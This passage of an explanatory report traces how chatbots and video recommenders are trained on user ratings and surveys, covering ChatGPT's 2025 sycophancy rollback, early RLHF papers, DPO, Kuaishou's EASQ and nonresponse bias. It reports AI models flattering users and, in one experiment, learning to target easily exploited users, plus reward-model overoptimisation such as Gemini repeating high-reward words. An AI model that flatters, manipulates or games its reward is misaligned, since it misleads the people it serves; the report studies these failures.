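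The researchers designed the simulated users to be easy to exploit, and they concede that the users' feedback was not realistic in every task. They also trained the models until approval stopped rising, using no other reward, whereas OpenAI combined thumbs ratings with several other signals. The experiment shows that user feedback can teach a model to target people, but not how often this happens in a commercial chatbot. OpenAI has reported no evidence that the April update singled out particular users.

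### What changed after the rollback

In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. In its longer post, it promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It was also adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and it planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give hands-on testing more weight. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not say in any of the three posts whether it still uses thumbs ratings as a reward.

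*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the model that replaced GPT-4o that August, quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The responses came from conversations representative of real use, but the reward no longer depended on whether the user was pleased. YouTube made a similar choice when it trained classifiers to find borderline videos instead of relying on viewers' satisfaction. OpenAI's method works only as well as the scorer recognises sycophancy, including the subtle kind that Cheng and colleagues studied. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published that October, added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

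Some users disliked the new model, which they found colder. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. By then OpenAI also let users choose a personality for the chatbot, such as candid or friendly.

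Other laboratories have published little about training on users' ratings. Meta has been the most explicit, concluding in 2026 that predictions of hearts and thumbs were unsuitable as direct rewards for its chatbot characters. Anthropic and Google both said in late 2025 that their newest models were less sycophantic, but a lower sycophancy score does not show which rewards produced it. The 2026 model documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, discussed earlier, are too general to show whether either company uses thumbs ratings as a reward.

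## How the two methods have influenced each other

Large platforms ranked items by predicted survey answers before anyone trained a language model with RLHF, but there is no good evidence that satisfaction surveys inspired reward models. Judging by the early RLHF papers, the two methods seem to have grown independently out of older research on learning from ratings. Direct borrowing came later and has gone in both directions.

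### The dates

Reuters' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017), which Arab News carried, gives the most specific date for YouTube's survey-based feature. Published on 29 November 2017, it reported that the feature had "arrived in January", which must mean January 2017. YouTube was then surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users. One version of the survey asked users to rate a recently watched video by choosing one of five answers, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". YouTube also began giving less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people mean different things by them. Eight years later, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training.

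*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) cites a YouTube spokeswoman who dated the change to 2016. She was describing a broader "focus on satisfaction" that also drew on shares, likes and dislikes, so the survey predictor may have come a few months after the first changes.

| Date | Platforms | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Facebook describes ranking stories by predicted survey ratings | |
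| January 2017 | YouTube starts ranking by predicted survey answers | |
| June 2017 | | Christiano and colleagues train simulated robots and game players on human choices |
| 2019 | | Ziegler and colleagues apply the method to GPT-2 |
| 2021 | Google reports training a recommender on predicted satisfaction | |
| 2022 | | OpenAI describes InstructGPT |

YouTube was therefore about five months ahead of the first deep-learning work on human preferences, and about five years ahead of InstructGPT.

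### What the early papers cite

Christiano and colleagues trace their method to research on robots and simple simulated tasks. They say they follow the same basic approach as Akrour and others, who in papers from 2012 and 2014 also learned a reward from people's preferences and then optimised it. Akrour's group asked people to compare whole runs of a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human effort. They also cite TAMER, a 2009 system that learned a reward function from a human trainer. Their review of earlier work does not mention recommenders or satisfaction surveys.

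Ziegler and colleagues cite research that used human judgements to improve translation, summaries and dialogue. They took the KL penalty from work by Jaques and others on generating music and conversation.

The closest documented link is in the 2020 paper on summaries, where Stiennon and colleagues write that their reward modelling approach "was developed in prior work on learning to rank", which researchers had used to order search results. Some of those earlier models learned from explicit judgements of the results and some from clicks. For example, if a searcher skips the first result and clicks the second, a model can treat the second as the winner of a comparison. Recommender researchers have long used the same idea. Kuaishou's main ranking model learns from pairs of videos with a loss called Bayesian personalised ranking, which has the same formula as the Bradley-Terry loss for reward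 models. Recommenders and reward models are therefore linked through methods used in search, but this link does not involve satisfaction surveys.

Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google, who trained a recommender on predicted survey answers, do not appear to have drawn on RLHF either. Their method follows the same three steps as the first paper on deep learning from human preferences, which was published four years earlier. Yet their review of earlier work covers reinforcement learning in games, robotics and recommenders, as well as reward design, but not learning from human preferences.

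Informal influence is possible even without citations. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, which has the same parent company as YouTube, and engineers at the two companies may have talked. But YouTube's feature did not become public until five months after that paper appeared. Facebook had publicly described its survey ratings in 2016, and the early RLHF papers don't mention those either.

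### A telephone assistant trained on a satisfaction survey

Spoken dialogue researchers had combined all three steps long before. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed surveying people who had used a telephone system and fitting a formula to predict their satisfaction from measurements of the call. Once the formula was known, they wrote, "user satisfaction ratings no longer need to be collected".

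Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, describes using such a formula as a reward. The experiment dates from around 2000, although the online copy is from 2011. Her system, ELVIS, read people their email over the phone. In the first stage, 73 people made 219 calls while ELVIS chose at random among several ways of running the conversation. After each call they answered nine questions, such as whether ELVIS had understood them and whether they would use it regularly. Walker added up the answers and fitted this formula, with the measurements on a common scale:

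satisfaction = 0.27 · completion + 0.54 · recognition − 0.09 · interruptions + 0.15 · rejections

Completion is whether the user reported finishing the task, and recognition is how well ELVIS recognized their speech. Interruptions are how often the user talked over ELVIS, and rejections are how often ELVIS said it had not understood. The formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much on calls not used to fit it.

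Walker then used each call's predicted satisfaction as its reward. A learning algorithm worked backwards from the rewards to find which choices had led to high ones, and selected one policy from about a million. The trained ELVIS led callers through a series of questions instead of waiting for them to say what they wanted. If several messages matched a request, it summarised them and started reading the first. In a test with six new users and 18 calls, the trained version did significantly better than the one that chose at random.

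The formula also had a flaw similar to those that later caused trouble for reward models. As written, its last term rewarded ELVIS for telling callers that it had not understood them. A more extensive search might have exploited this, but ELVIS had little opportunity to do so because Walker did not let it vary how it handled rejections. The reward also still partly depended on survey answers, because ELVIS had to ask each caller whether they had finished the task.

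The dialogue system ELVIS is a closer precedent for training ChatGPT on its users' ratings than anything YouTube did in 2017, because ELVIS learned how to conduct conversations from the people who had taken part in them. A later dialogue paper, *Learning from Real Users* (2015), drew on both of the other fields. It cites a method that uses collaborative filtering, the recommender technique of inferring one person's ratings from those of similar people, to predict satisfaction. It also cites a robotics paper on active reward learning, whose way of choosing questions resembles how Christiano and colleagues picked clips.

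### A proposal to join the two fields

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that better recommenders would help align future AI. They expected both to have too little high-quality human feedback. Recommenders seemed a good place to work on that problem because they have millions of users, whose feedback would reflect more of what people care about than experiments with simulated robots could. Success would also be useful immediately. They guessed that making recommenders serve their users' values would solve 1% to 10% of the alignment problem for human-level AI, though Vendrov had very little confidence in these numbers.

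They also saw a danger that a pleasant and trustworthy recommender might give people false confidence in AI, even though the methods behind it could fail in more capable systems. Another danger was that a company that learned to reduce anger in a feed could use the same control to increase it.

Vendrov and Nixon described YouTube and other popular recommenders as optimised for easily measured quantities such as clicks and time spent. This was already out of date, since YouTube (2019) had written in January that it had updated its system a few years earlier to focus on satisfaction, measured partly by surveys. Vendrov and Nixon wanted to bring the two fields together, but they seem to have overlooked the closest existing example.

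A commenter on the proposal later described how it could go wrong. Suppose a company can afford to collect only a few thousand judgements that users have made on reflection. If it trains a reward model on them and then trains the recommender to score highly, the reward model might give high scores to terrible posts unlike any in its training data, such as posts encouraging suicide. This would be the same overoptimisation that occurs in RLHF. No platform has reported a failure that serious, but Google later had a milder one when it tried RLHF in a recommender.

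### What chatbots took from recommenders

Meta's work on heart reactions is the clearest case of recommenders influencing language models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, published in July 2025, says its approach "draws inspiration" from the long history of learning from implicit signals in recommendation. It cites a 2016 paper on YouTube's neural networks and a Facebook model trained on clicks.

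Platforms had added surveys to correct these engagement signals, which caused similar trouble in the chatbot by leading it to say goodbye too early. The documented influence therefore comes from recommenders in general, with no visible contribution from the surveys.

### Direct preference optimisation

Language model alignment has also influenced how recommenders use surveys. In January 2026, Li and colleagues at Kuaishou presented EASQ, a system that adjusts a video recommender to questionnaire answers, and wrote that advances in aligning language models inspired it. The main technique they adopted is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF.

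DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which appeared earlier in the discussion of InstructGPT. That formula gives the policy π in terms of the reward *r* and the starting model π₀. It can also be solved for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β · log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ) + *c*(*x*)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so *c*(*x*) cancels out and leaves

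L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ] )

This loss contains no separate reward model, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. Training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely than under the starting model.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the implied rewards differ by 0.1 · log 4, or 0.14. The policy therefore gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(0.14), or 53%, and the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.63. To raise the probability to 82%, training would have to multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e^15, or about 3.3 million. DPO can therefore move a policy very far from its starting point, just as reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty can.

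### EASQ: survey answers in a video recommender

EASQ forms each comparison from two videos with different questionnaire answers and treats the one with the better answer as preferred. Li and colleagues set out the theory for two videos shown to the same user. But with one answer per ten thousand views, someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer about once every 50 days, so same-user pairs must come mostly from people who answer unusually often. If the pairs also mix different users, differences in how strictly people rate videos no longer cancel out. Even one user's two answers may come from different days and moods.

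The recommender has two branches. The main branch learns from behaviour and produces the ranking that users see. The satisfaction branch learns to predict which of two videos got the better survey answer. It has its own small networks and a small adapter in the lower layers, built with LoRA, a technique that also came from language models. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large grid of weights. LoRA leaves that grid unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two thin grids. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid has a million weights, while two thin grids with a width of eight have 16,000 in total. A few survey answers can train 16,000 weights more reliably than a million.

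The main branch can read the adapter's output and the satisfaction branch can read the main layers, but neither can change what it reads. This keeps the large volume of behavioural data from overwhelming the survey answers and, as in Google's design, protects the main network from noisy survey data.

The DPO loss then trains the main branch on the survey pairs. Ordinary DPO would compare the main branch with a frozen earlier copy, but Kuaishou's recommender learns continuously, and Li and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would soon be out of date, so they use the satisfaction branch instead.

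This substitution changes what the formula does. In a language model, π₀ holds the policy near its starting point, whereas in EASQ it pulls the main branch towards the satisfaction branch's ranking. The recommender stays close to its usual behaviour because it still trains on clicks and watch time, much as OpenAI kept rewarding InstructGPT for predicting ordinary text. The proof that DPO reaches the same result as RLHF assumes a fixed π₀, so it does not apply to EASQ.

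In offline tests in two parts of the app, EASQ ranked a satisfying video first 47.7% and 51.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best of three rival methods that also used survey answers. These margins may be less reliable than they look. All six hit rates published for two of the rivals in the first part of the app are multiples of 1/32, which strongly suggests a sample of about 32 users. In a sample that small, one user would change the result by about three percentage points.

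The live test was much larger. It ran for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic and compared EASQ with the existing recommender:

| Measure | First part of the app | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

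The pattern is similar in both parts of the app, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and the survey figures come from users' own answers. Li and colleagues call the main gains statistically significant but give no margins of error. The retention effect is about as small as the increase in sessions in Meta's test, and a seven-day experiment can hardly measure seven-day retention more than once. Li and colleagues also take the rise in time spent as a sign of "sustained user value", which a week of extra viewing does not show.

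It is also unclear how much of the gain came from DPO, because the live test added all of EASQ at once. In offline tests that removed one component at a time, results got worse without the DPO loss, but removing the adapter caused the largest drop.

### Google tries RLHF in a recommender

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) borrowed more directly in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, but had problems. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and YouTube, worked on a short-video platform with billions of users, where they used Gemini, Google's language model, to suggest subjects a user had never watched. Gemini took two of the user's existing interests, such as photography and dogs, and named a new group of topics. An ordinary recommender chose videos from that group.

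The researchers had used fewer than 8,000 examples to fine-tune Gemini for this, but some of its suggestions had no sensible connection to the user's interests. They therefore tried standard RLHF, with a reward model trained on how users had responded to earlier suggestions. After 5,000 training steps, the share of Gemini's answers in the required format had dropped from over 99% to 2%. Its suggestions also kept repeating words that earned high rewards, including "cat", "toys" and "BTS", the name of a pop group.

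The researchers concluded that RLHF suits free conversation better than tasks with a strict format and vocabulary. This conclusion may be too general to draw from one failure. A KL penalty should discourage this kind of collapse, but they do not report whether they used one or how strong it was.

They solved this with best-of-n sampling. They left the suggesting model unchanged, had it produce five times as many suggestions as they needed, and kept those scored highest by a second language model trained on users' feedback. This selection can make any suggestion at most five times as likely as before, so "cat" could not dominate the suggestions unless the first model already produced it often. The system could also generate and score suggestions in advance and store the results, because it made them for pairs of interests instead of individual users.

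The researchers trained the scoring model in two ways, on average feedback for each suggestion and on comparisons between suggestions. Training on average feedback worked slightly better in live tests and took half as long. They think training on comparisons may have left the scores badly calibrated for new suggestions. Training the scoring model for 100,000 steps instead of 50,000 made the live results worse, which they attribute to overfitting.

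In live tests, the selected suggestions led people to play and finish more of the recommended videos and explore more subjects. The share of unfamiliar material fell slightly but remained higher than with any other method on the platform. The researchers describe the result as greater user satisfaction, but they used plays, likes, shares and skips as feedback and did not ask users whether they were satisfied.

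## What the cases share: few answers, unrepresentative raters, mixed objectives

The main systems described so far compare as follows:

| System | Who rates | Question | How often an answer exists | Label | Combined with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | viewers | rate this video from one to five stars | not published | four or five stars count as satisfied | clicks, watch time, shares and likes; quality classifiers can overrule |
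| Google's unnamed platform | users | rate a recent item from one to five | about 2% of surveys | four or five counts as satisfied | engagement, by multiplication with a cut-off |
| Facebook Reels (UTIS) | viewers in random sessions | how well does this video match your interests? | thousands of answers a day | yes or no | the ranking score, by a modest boost or demotion |
| Retentive Relevance | users in 18 countries | how likely are you to return for more like this? | 63,708 answers in all | likely or unlikely, without neutral answers | the ranking score, by boosts and demotions at thresholds |
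| Kuaishou (EASQ) | viewers who have watched for a while | are you satisfied with this video? | under one in 10,000 views | pairs of videos, one with the better answer | clicks and watch time, during training |
| InstructGPT | about 40 contractors | rank four to nine responses | nearly every prompt assigned | pairs of responses | a KL penalty and ordinary text prediction |
| Meta AI | users who choose to react | none | about 0.1% of messages | heart or no heart | helpfulness and safety rewards, by a weighted sum |
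| ChatGPT, April 2025 | users who choose to react | thumbs up or down | not published | not published | rewards for correctness, safety and other goals |

Users come to watch or chat, so they seldom answer requests for feedback. InstructGPT's contractors answered almost everything OpenAI gave them, so the number of answers was limited by how much work OpenAI would pay for.

### Predicting the answers nobody gave

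*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes training with a separate reward model as a form of semi-supervised learning, because the policy can also learn from examples that nobody has rated. The scores for unrated items depend on an assumption about how those items relate to the rated ones, and the systems in the table make different assumptions.

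Google's predictor uses representations of users and items that the recommender has learned from behaviour. This lets it score a video that has no survey answers by using ratings of videos with similar audiences, on the assumption that such videos are about equally satisfying. Suppose people with back pain spend about as long watching a magnet seller's video as a physiotherapist's. The recommender is then likely to represent the two videos similarly, so good ratings for the physiotherapist's video also raise the predicted rating of the magnet seller's.

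Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) built a similar predictor in *SAQRec*, using data from Kuaishou. They call it a reward model and cite RLHF as the motivation, more than a year before EASQ borrowed from the same field. They froze the user and video representations while training the predictor so that it would also work on videos without answers. Training would otherwise have changed only the representations of surveyed users and videos, and the predictor might have fitted the rest poorly.

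UTIS relies mainly on the ranking model's predictions of behaviour, such as likes and watch time, and assumes that the same behaviour means much the same thing for every kind of video. But people may watch a cat video to the end because they enjoy it, and a political row because it annoys them. If most of the survey answers concern cats, the predictor will learn that long viewing is a sign of satisfaction. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that a single survey predictor performed differently across subjects, such as cats and politics, and across users. They thought extra answers might be needed where the predictor was weak. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) also lists users with little engagement history among the unsolved problems.

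Resampling is a different kind of remedy because it adds no information about unrated items. Meta raised the share of hearts in its training data, which gave the reward model more examples of a rare reaction. But Meta still labelled every response without a heart as 0, which assumed that a missing heart was a sign of a less lovable response.

InstructGPT's reward model and Meta's heart predictor both started as pretrained language models, which gives them an advantage with new material. A recommender that depends on viewing history has little data on a new video, but a language model can process any text. After learning that raters like clear explanations of mortgages, it can give a sensible score to an explanation of pensions. This assumes that raters would apply the same standards to both subjects, and that the reward model has learned those standards rather than something correlated with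 them. The second assumption partly failed for OpenAI's reward model for summaries, which overvalued length.

Predicted answers can be more useful than the real ones alone. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a chatbot that asked people whether it had solved their problem. Most did not reply. The developers used the replies they received to train a model that predicted the missing ones from details such as whether the user had clicked "None of the above". They left out whether the user had asked for a human agent, even though it would have predicted the replies well, because they thought a bad experience caused the request. Training on the predicted replies gave better results on held-out data than training on the real ones, but the developers could not say whether the people who stayed silent resembled those who replied.

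All these methods need the following condition to hold, at least roughly:

P(satisfied | *x*, *y*, answered) = P(satisfied | *x*, *y*)

Among users and items that look the same to the model, people who answer must be as satisfied as people who don't. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". A larger network or a better loss cannot show whether it holds, because the data contains no opinions from people who didn't answer.

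### When satisfied people answer more often

Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 viewers, of whom 60% are satisfied. Satisfied viewers answer 3% of the time and dissatisfied ones 1%. The platform gets 180 answers from the 6,000 satisfied viewers and 40 from the 4,000 dissatisfied ones, so 82% of its answers are favourable. If it surveys ten times as many people, it gets 1,800 and 400 answers, and the share is still 82%. Choosing whom to survey at random doesn't help either, because the bias comes from who answers once the question appears.

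The size of this nonresponse bias follows from the odds:

observed odds = true odds × (response rate if satisfied / response rate if dissatisfied)

The true odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ratio of response rates is 3, so the observed odds are 4.5 and the observed share is 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

If the ratio were 3 for every video and every user, the predictor would overstate satisfaction everywhere but still rank the videos correctly. The harm would come from fixed cut-offs. A video that satisfies half its viewers has true odds of 1 but observed odds of 3, so its predicted satisfaction would be 75%, right at Google's cut-off.

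The ranking goes wrong when the ratio varies between videos. If annoyed viewers of news answer as readily as pleased ones, a news video that satisfies 75% of its viewers gets an accurate prediction of 75%. A comedy video that satisfies only 60%, but whose pleased viewers are three times as likely to answer as its annoyed ones, gets a prediction of 82% and ranks above the news video.

Google has measured this kind of bias. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that response rates on a large recommender rose with satisfaction scores. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) found a similar gap in customer service, using a model to estimate customers' satisfaction from transcripts, including those of people who never returned a survey. Predicted satisfaction averaged 3.62 for the 537 customers who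 had returned one and 2.91 for the other 8,343, or about 2.95 overall. The researchers could check the model only against customers who had answered, so the estimates for the others depend on the assumption that similar transcripts reflect similar opinions.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) analysed when US government employees answered a workplace survey. The share of dissatisfied answers declined over the survey period. If that trend continued among people who never answered, they were more satisfied than the people who did.

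The strength of the bias also varies by question. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimated how far people's opinions affected whether they answered questions in a US election survey. The correction was large for life satisfaction, moderate for views on unemployment and the economy, and indistinguishable from zero for trust in the media and views on the death penalty. A platform therefore can't assume that a correction from another survey, or from another question in its own survey, will apply.

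Surveys may still be more representative than likes and dismissals. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the Google study on rewards, argues that they are, because most users never like or dismiss anything. Hearts and thumbs ratings on chatbots have the same weakness.

### What weighting can and cannot correct

The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting. The platform estimates each person's probability of answering and divides the loss on their answer by that probability. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of answering then counts 100 times, and one from someone with a 3% chance counts about 33 times.

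Whether this works depends on what makes people answer. Suppose half of the 10,000 viewers are younger and half are older. In the first case, only age affects who answers. Younger viewers answer 1% of the time and older viewers 3%, and 50% of the younger viewers and 70% of the older ones are satisfied. In the second case, only viewers' opinions affect who answers, at the same 3% and 1% rates as before, and 60% of each age group are satisfied.

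| What determines who answers | Group | Satisfied answers | Dissatisfied answers | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | younger | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Age | older | 105 | 45 | 33 |
| Opinion | younger | 90 | 20 | 45 |
| Opinion | older | 90 | 20 | 45 |

When age determines who answers, 65% of the raw answers are favourable. Weighting by age counts the 25 satisfied younger viewers as 2,500 and the 105 satisfied older viewers as 3,500, which gives the correct 60%. When opinion determines who answers, both age groups have a response rate of 2.2% and get the same weight, so the result stays at 82%.

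Weighting by activity fails for the same reason. It can correct how much heavy users count compared with light ones, but satisfied people remain overrepresented within both groups. The right weights would be 33 for each favourable answer and 100 for each unfavourable one, but the platform would have to know what the viewers who didn't answer thought to calculate them.

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues used a more detailed version of this correction. They added a second head to the satisfaction predictor to estimate the probability of a response from information about the user, the item and the occasion. Because only about 2% of surveys got a response, they discarded unanswered surveys until the two outcomes were equally common, then corrected the predicted probabilities to compensate. The response head learned faster and more accurately this way. An unanswered survey is a valid label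 for this head because it predicts whether people answer, not whether they like the item.

They also limited the weights to a range set by the middle half of the predicted response rates. This kept a few people with very large weights from dominating training, but it also left the least responsive users underrepresented.

The correction improved predictions for people and items with low response rates without making predictions for the others worse. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among the groups of users who answered least often and rose slightly in the group that answered most. These results suggest that the old predictor had worked less well for some users, but they don't show that the new one removed the bias.

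Christakopoulou and colleagues write that the estimates are unbiased when the response probabilities are accurate. That also requires that opinion not affect who answers once the model has accounted for the user, item and occasion. If satisfied people are still three times as likely to answer, 82% of the answers about a video that satisfies 60% will be favourable, and giving all those answers the same weight, however large, won't change that share. A predictor flexible enough to fit every combination of user and item separately would give the same predictions with or without the weights. Weighting helps when the predictor can't fit different kinds of users separately, because it stops those who answer often from having too much influence on the predictions.

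Zhang and colleagues tested weighting by removing it and measuring how often their recommender ranked the last video a user had clicked first out of 100. That share fell from 36.4% to 35.2%, which is evidence about predicting clicks. Their data also included only users who had responded to questionnaires, 9,756 in all, and weighting those users' answers cannot make them represent people who never respond.

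The same problem arises with items that nobody rates. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared members' guesses on the film site MovieLens about how they would rate films they had not seen with their later ratings. Members later rated only 551 of the 25,438 films, and their guesses for these were much higher than for the full set. Weighting reduced that difference from 0.79 standard deviations to 0.08, but the difference in popularity between the rated films and the full set barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.46. Many guesses were for obscure films that almost nobody later rated, and no rated film could represent them.

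Weighting also makes estimates less precise. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example where age determines who answers, 200 weighted answers are as precise as 150 equally weighted ones. In the MovieLens study, 551 weighted answers were as precise as 164 equally weighted ones.

Correcting for the effect of opinion on who answers requires information about the people who don't. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* gets this from the timing of answers, assuming that people could respond at any time during the survey and that their willingness to respond changed slowly. A survey panel in a video feed appears for only seconds, but a platform could compare people who answer the first survey they see with those who answer only after seeing several. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues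 describe the ideal as an experiment in which everyone has to answer. Paying a random sample of users enough that nearly all respond would come close.

### Hired raters answer everything, but there are few of them

RLHF developers already pay people to answer, so selection happens when a company chooses which raters to recruit and keep.

A large number of ratings can come from only a few people. InstructGPT's 33,207 reward-model prompts come to about 830 for each of the 40 contractors. Suppose half of all users like blunt criticism of their writing. In a random sample of 40 people, the share who like it would typically be off by about eight percentage points. Asking each of them 830 times would measure their own tastes very precisely but would not reduce that error. In the earlier survey example, 220 viewers gave one answer each, so the random error is only about three points, but nonresponse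 bias adds 22.

The contractors were not a random sample either, because OpenAI recruited them partly for agreeing with its researchers. This makes the labels more consistent but the raters less varied.

Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models, which raises questions about who these people are and how their workplace affects their judgements. Outsiders can rarely find out because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly released model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies also filter the data they buy. In a typical contract of about six weeks, they expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. If they count disagreement with whoever wrote the instructions as poor quality, they may remove some minority opinions along with the careless work.

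A reward model may not reflect all of its raters, even if the panel is varied. Suppose people ask for a peanut noodle recipe, and the language model can give a short one or a longer one with an allergy warning and a peanut substitute. Among raters, 80% prefer the short recipe by one point of reward, so they choose it 73% of the time. The other 20% live with someone who has an allergy, so they prefer the longer one by six points and choose it almost every time.

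The short version wins about 59% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons would put it ahead by 0.34 points, and training would favour it for everyone. But the average reward is higher for the warning, by 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1, or 0.4 points. The pooled comparisons give too little weight to the minority's strong preference, because each choice counts once however much it matters to the rater. Anthropic's early raters could record the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that training used only which response they preferred. Averaging rewards is also problematic, because it assumes that a point matters equally to everyone.

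*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) examined this problem with Pew Research Center polls on political and social issues, each answered by thousands of people. It compared the ranking of answers by average reward with the ranking that pooled comparisons would produce, which can be different. The pooled ranking can also depend on which answers raters compare, even if their opinions stay the same. On many questions, however, different groups gave such similar answers that a single reward model would probably have been adequate. These were poll answers, not chatbot ratings, but they suggest that pooling matters most on subjects that divide people.

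### Personal predictions and pooled ones

A satisfaction predictor avoids some of this conflict because, unlike InstructGPT's reward model, it can score the same output differently for different people.

On matters of taste, personal predictions have an advantage over pooled ones. If 70% of people like short explanations and 30% like long ones, a system that follows the pooled preference will give everyone a short one and disappoint the 30%, while a good personal predictor could please nearly everyone. On matters of fact, pooling can be a safeguard, because a pooled predictor would give flat-earth videos a low score even for the few viewers who love them. YouTube uses personal predictions for satisfaction and the consensus of outside evaluators for borderline content.

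Pooling ratings protects people only when most raters are right. If most raters find a false claim persuasive, a reward model trained on the pooled ratings will favour it for everyone, including the people who would have noticed the error.

Even a personal predictor depends heavily on other people's answers. Most viewers have answered few surveys or none, so the predictor estimates their opinions from the answers of respondents who behave similarly. Two viewers with the same viewing history, device and location will get the same prediction even if one enjoys the videos and the other regrets them. The least active users may also benefit less. Zhang and colleagues found smaller improvements for them than for moderately and very active users, and considered their short histories harder to interpret.

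Personal predictions also depend on how generously a viewer rates videos in general, as well as on how much a given video appeals to them. Suppose one viewer has a predicted satisfaction of 0.80 for a video and 0.85 on average, and another has 0.60 for a video and 0.40 on average. A cut-off of 0.75 would accept the first viewer's video, which is slightly worse than usual for that viewer, and reject the second viewer's, which is much better than usual.

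*Baseline and Incremental* recommends one way to handle this, which is to keep the original prediction in the ranking formula and add a separate term for how much the item adds to what the viewer would do anyway. On Instagram, the researchers compared versions with neither term, one term or both. The version with both did better than either single-term version in 11 of 13 combinations of term and metric, although not every difference was significant. The terms concerned engagement, so the results do not show whether the method would work as well for survey predictions.

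Under either approach, averages can hide what happens to small groups. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% average change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. They cite an experiment in which YouTube tried to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Predicted approval is only one part of each system, and the rule for combining it with other goals can decide what users see. Suppose the viewer with back pain has three candidate videos. Each has a predicted engagement and a predicted satisfaction between 0 and 1, and a classifier has estimated the probability that it is harmful:

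| Video | Engagement | Satisfaction | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets that cure back pain | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A physiotherapist's exercises | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| "You won't believe this X-ray" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The magnet video is well liked but harmful, because some viewers will buy magnets instead of seeing a doctor. The X-ray video is clickbait that people watch and regret. The next table ranks the videos by multiplication with Google's cut-off, by threshold boosts with the values used earlier for Retentive Relevance, by a weighted sum with two different penalties for harm, and by a hard constraint:

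| Rule | Magnets | Exercises | X-ray | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement × satisfaction, or 0 if satisfaction is 0.75 or less | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0 | Magnets |
| Engagement, with a boost above 0.76 and a demotion below 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 | X-ray |
| Engagement + satisfaction − 0.1 × harm | 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.19 | Magnets |
| Engagement + satisfaction − 0.5 × harm | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.15 | Exercises |
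| Exclude harm above 0.5, then engagement + satisfaction | excluded | 1.55 | 1.20 | Exercises |

Multiplication with a cut-off deals firmly with the clickbait but lets the magnet video win, since harm does not enter the formula.

Threshold boosts produce the worst result for satisfaction. The X-ray video loses only 0.04 points for its low predicted satisfaction and stays ahead on engagement. If it were removed, the magnet video would win, because the magnet and exercise videos get the same boost. Larger adjustments would remove the X-ray clickbait but wouldn't separate the magnet video from the exercise video.

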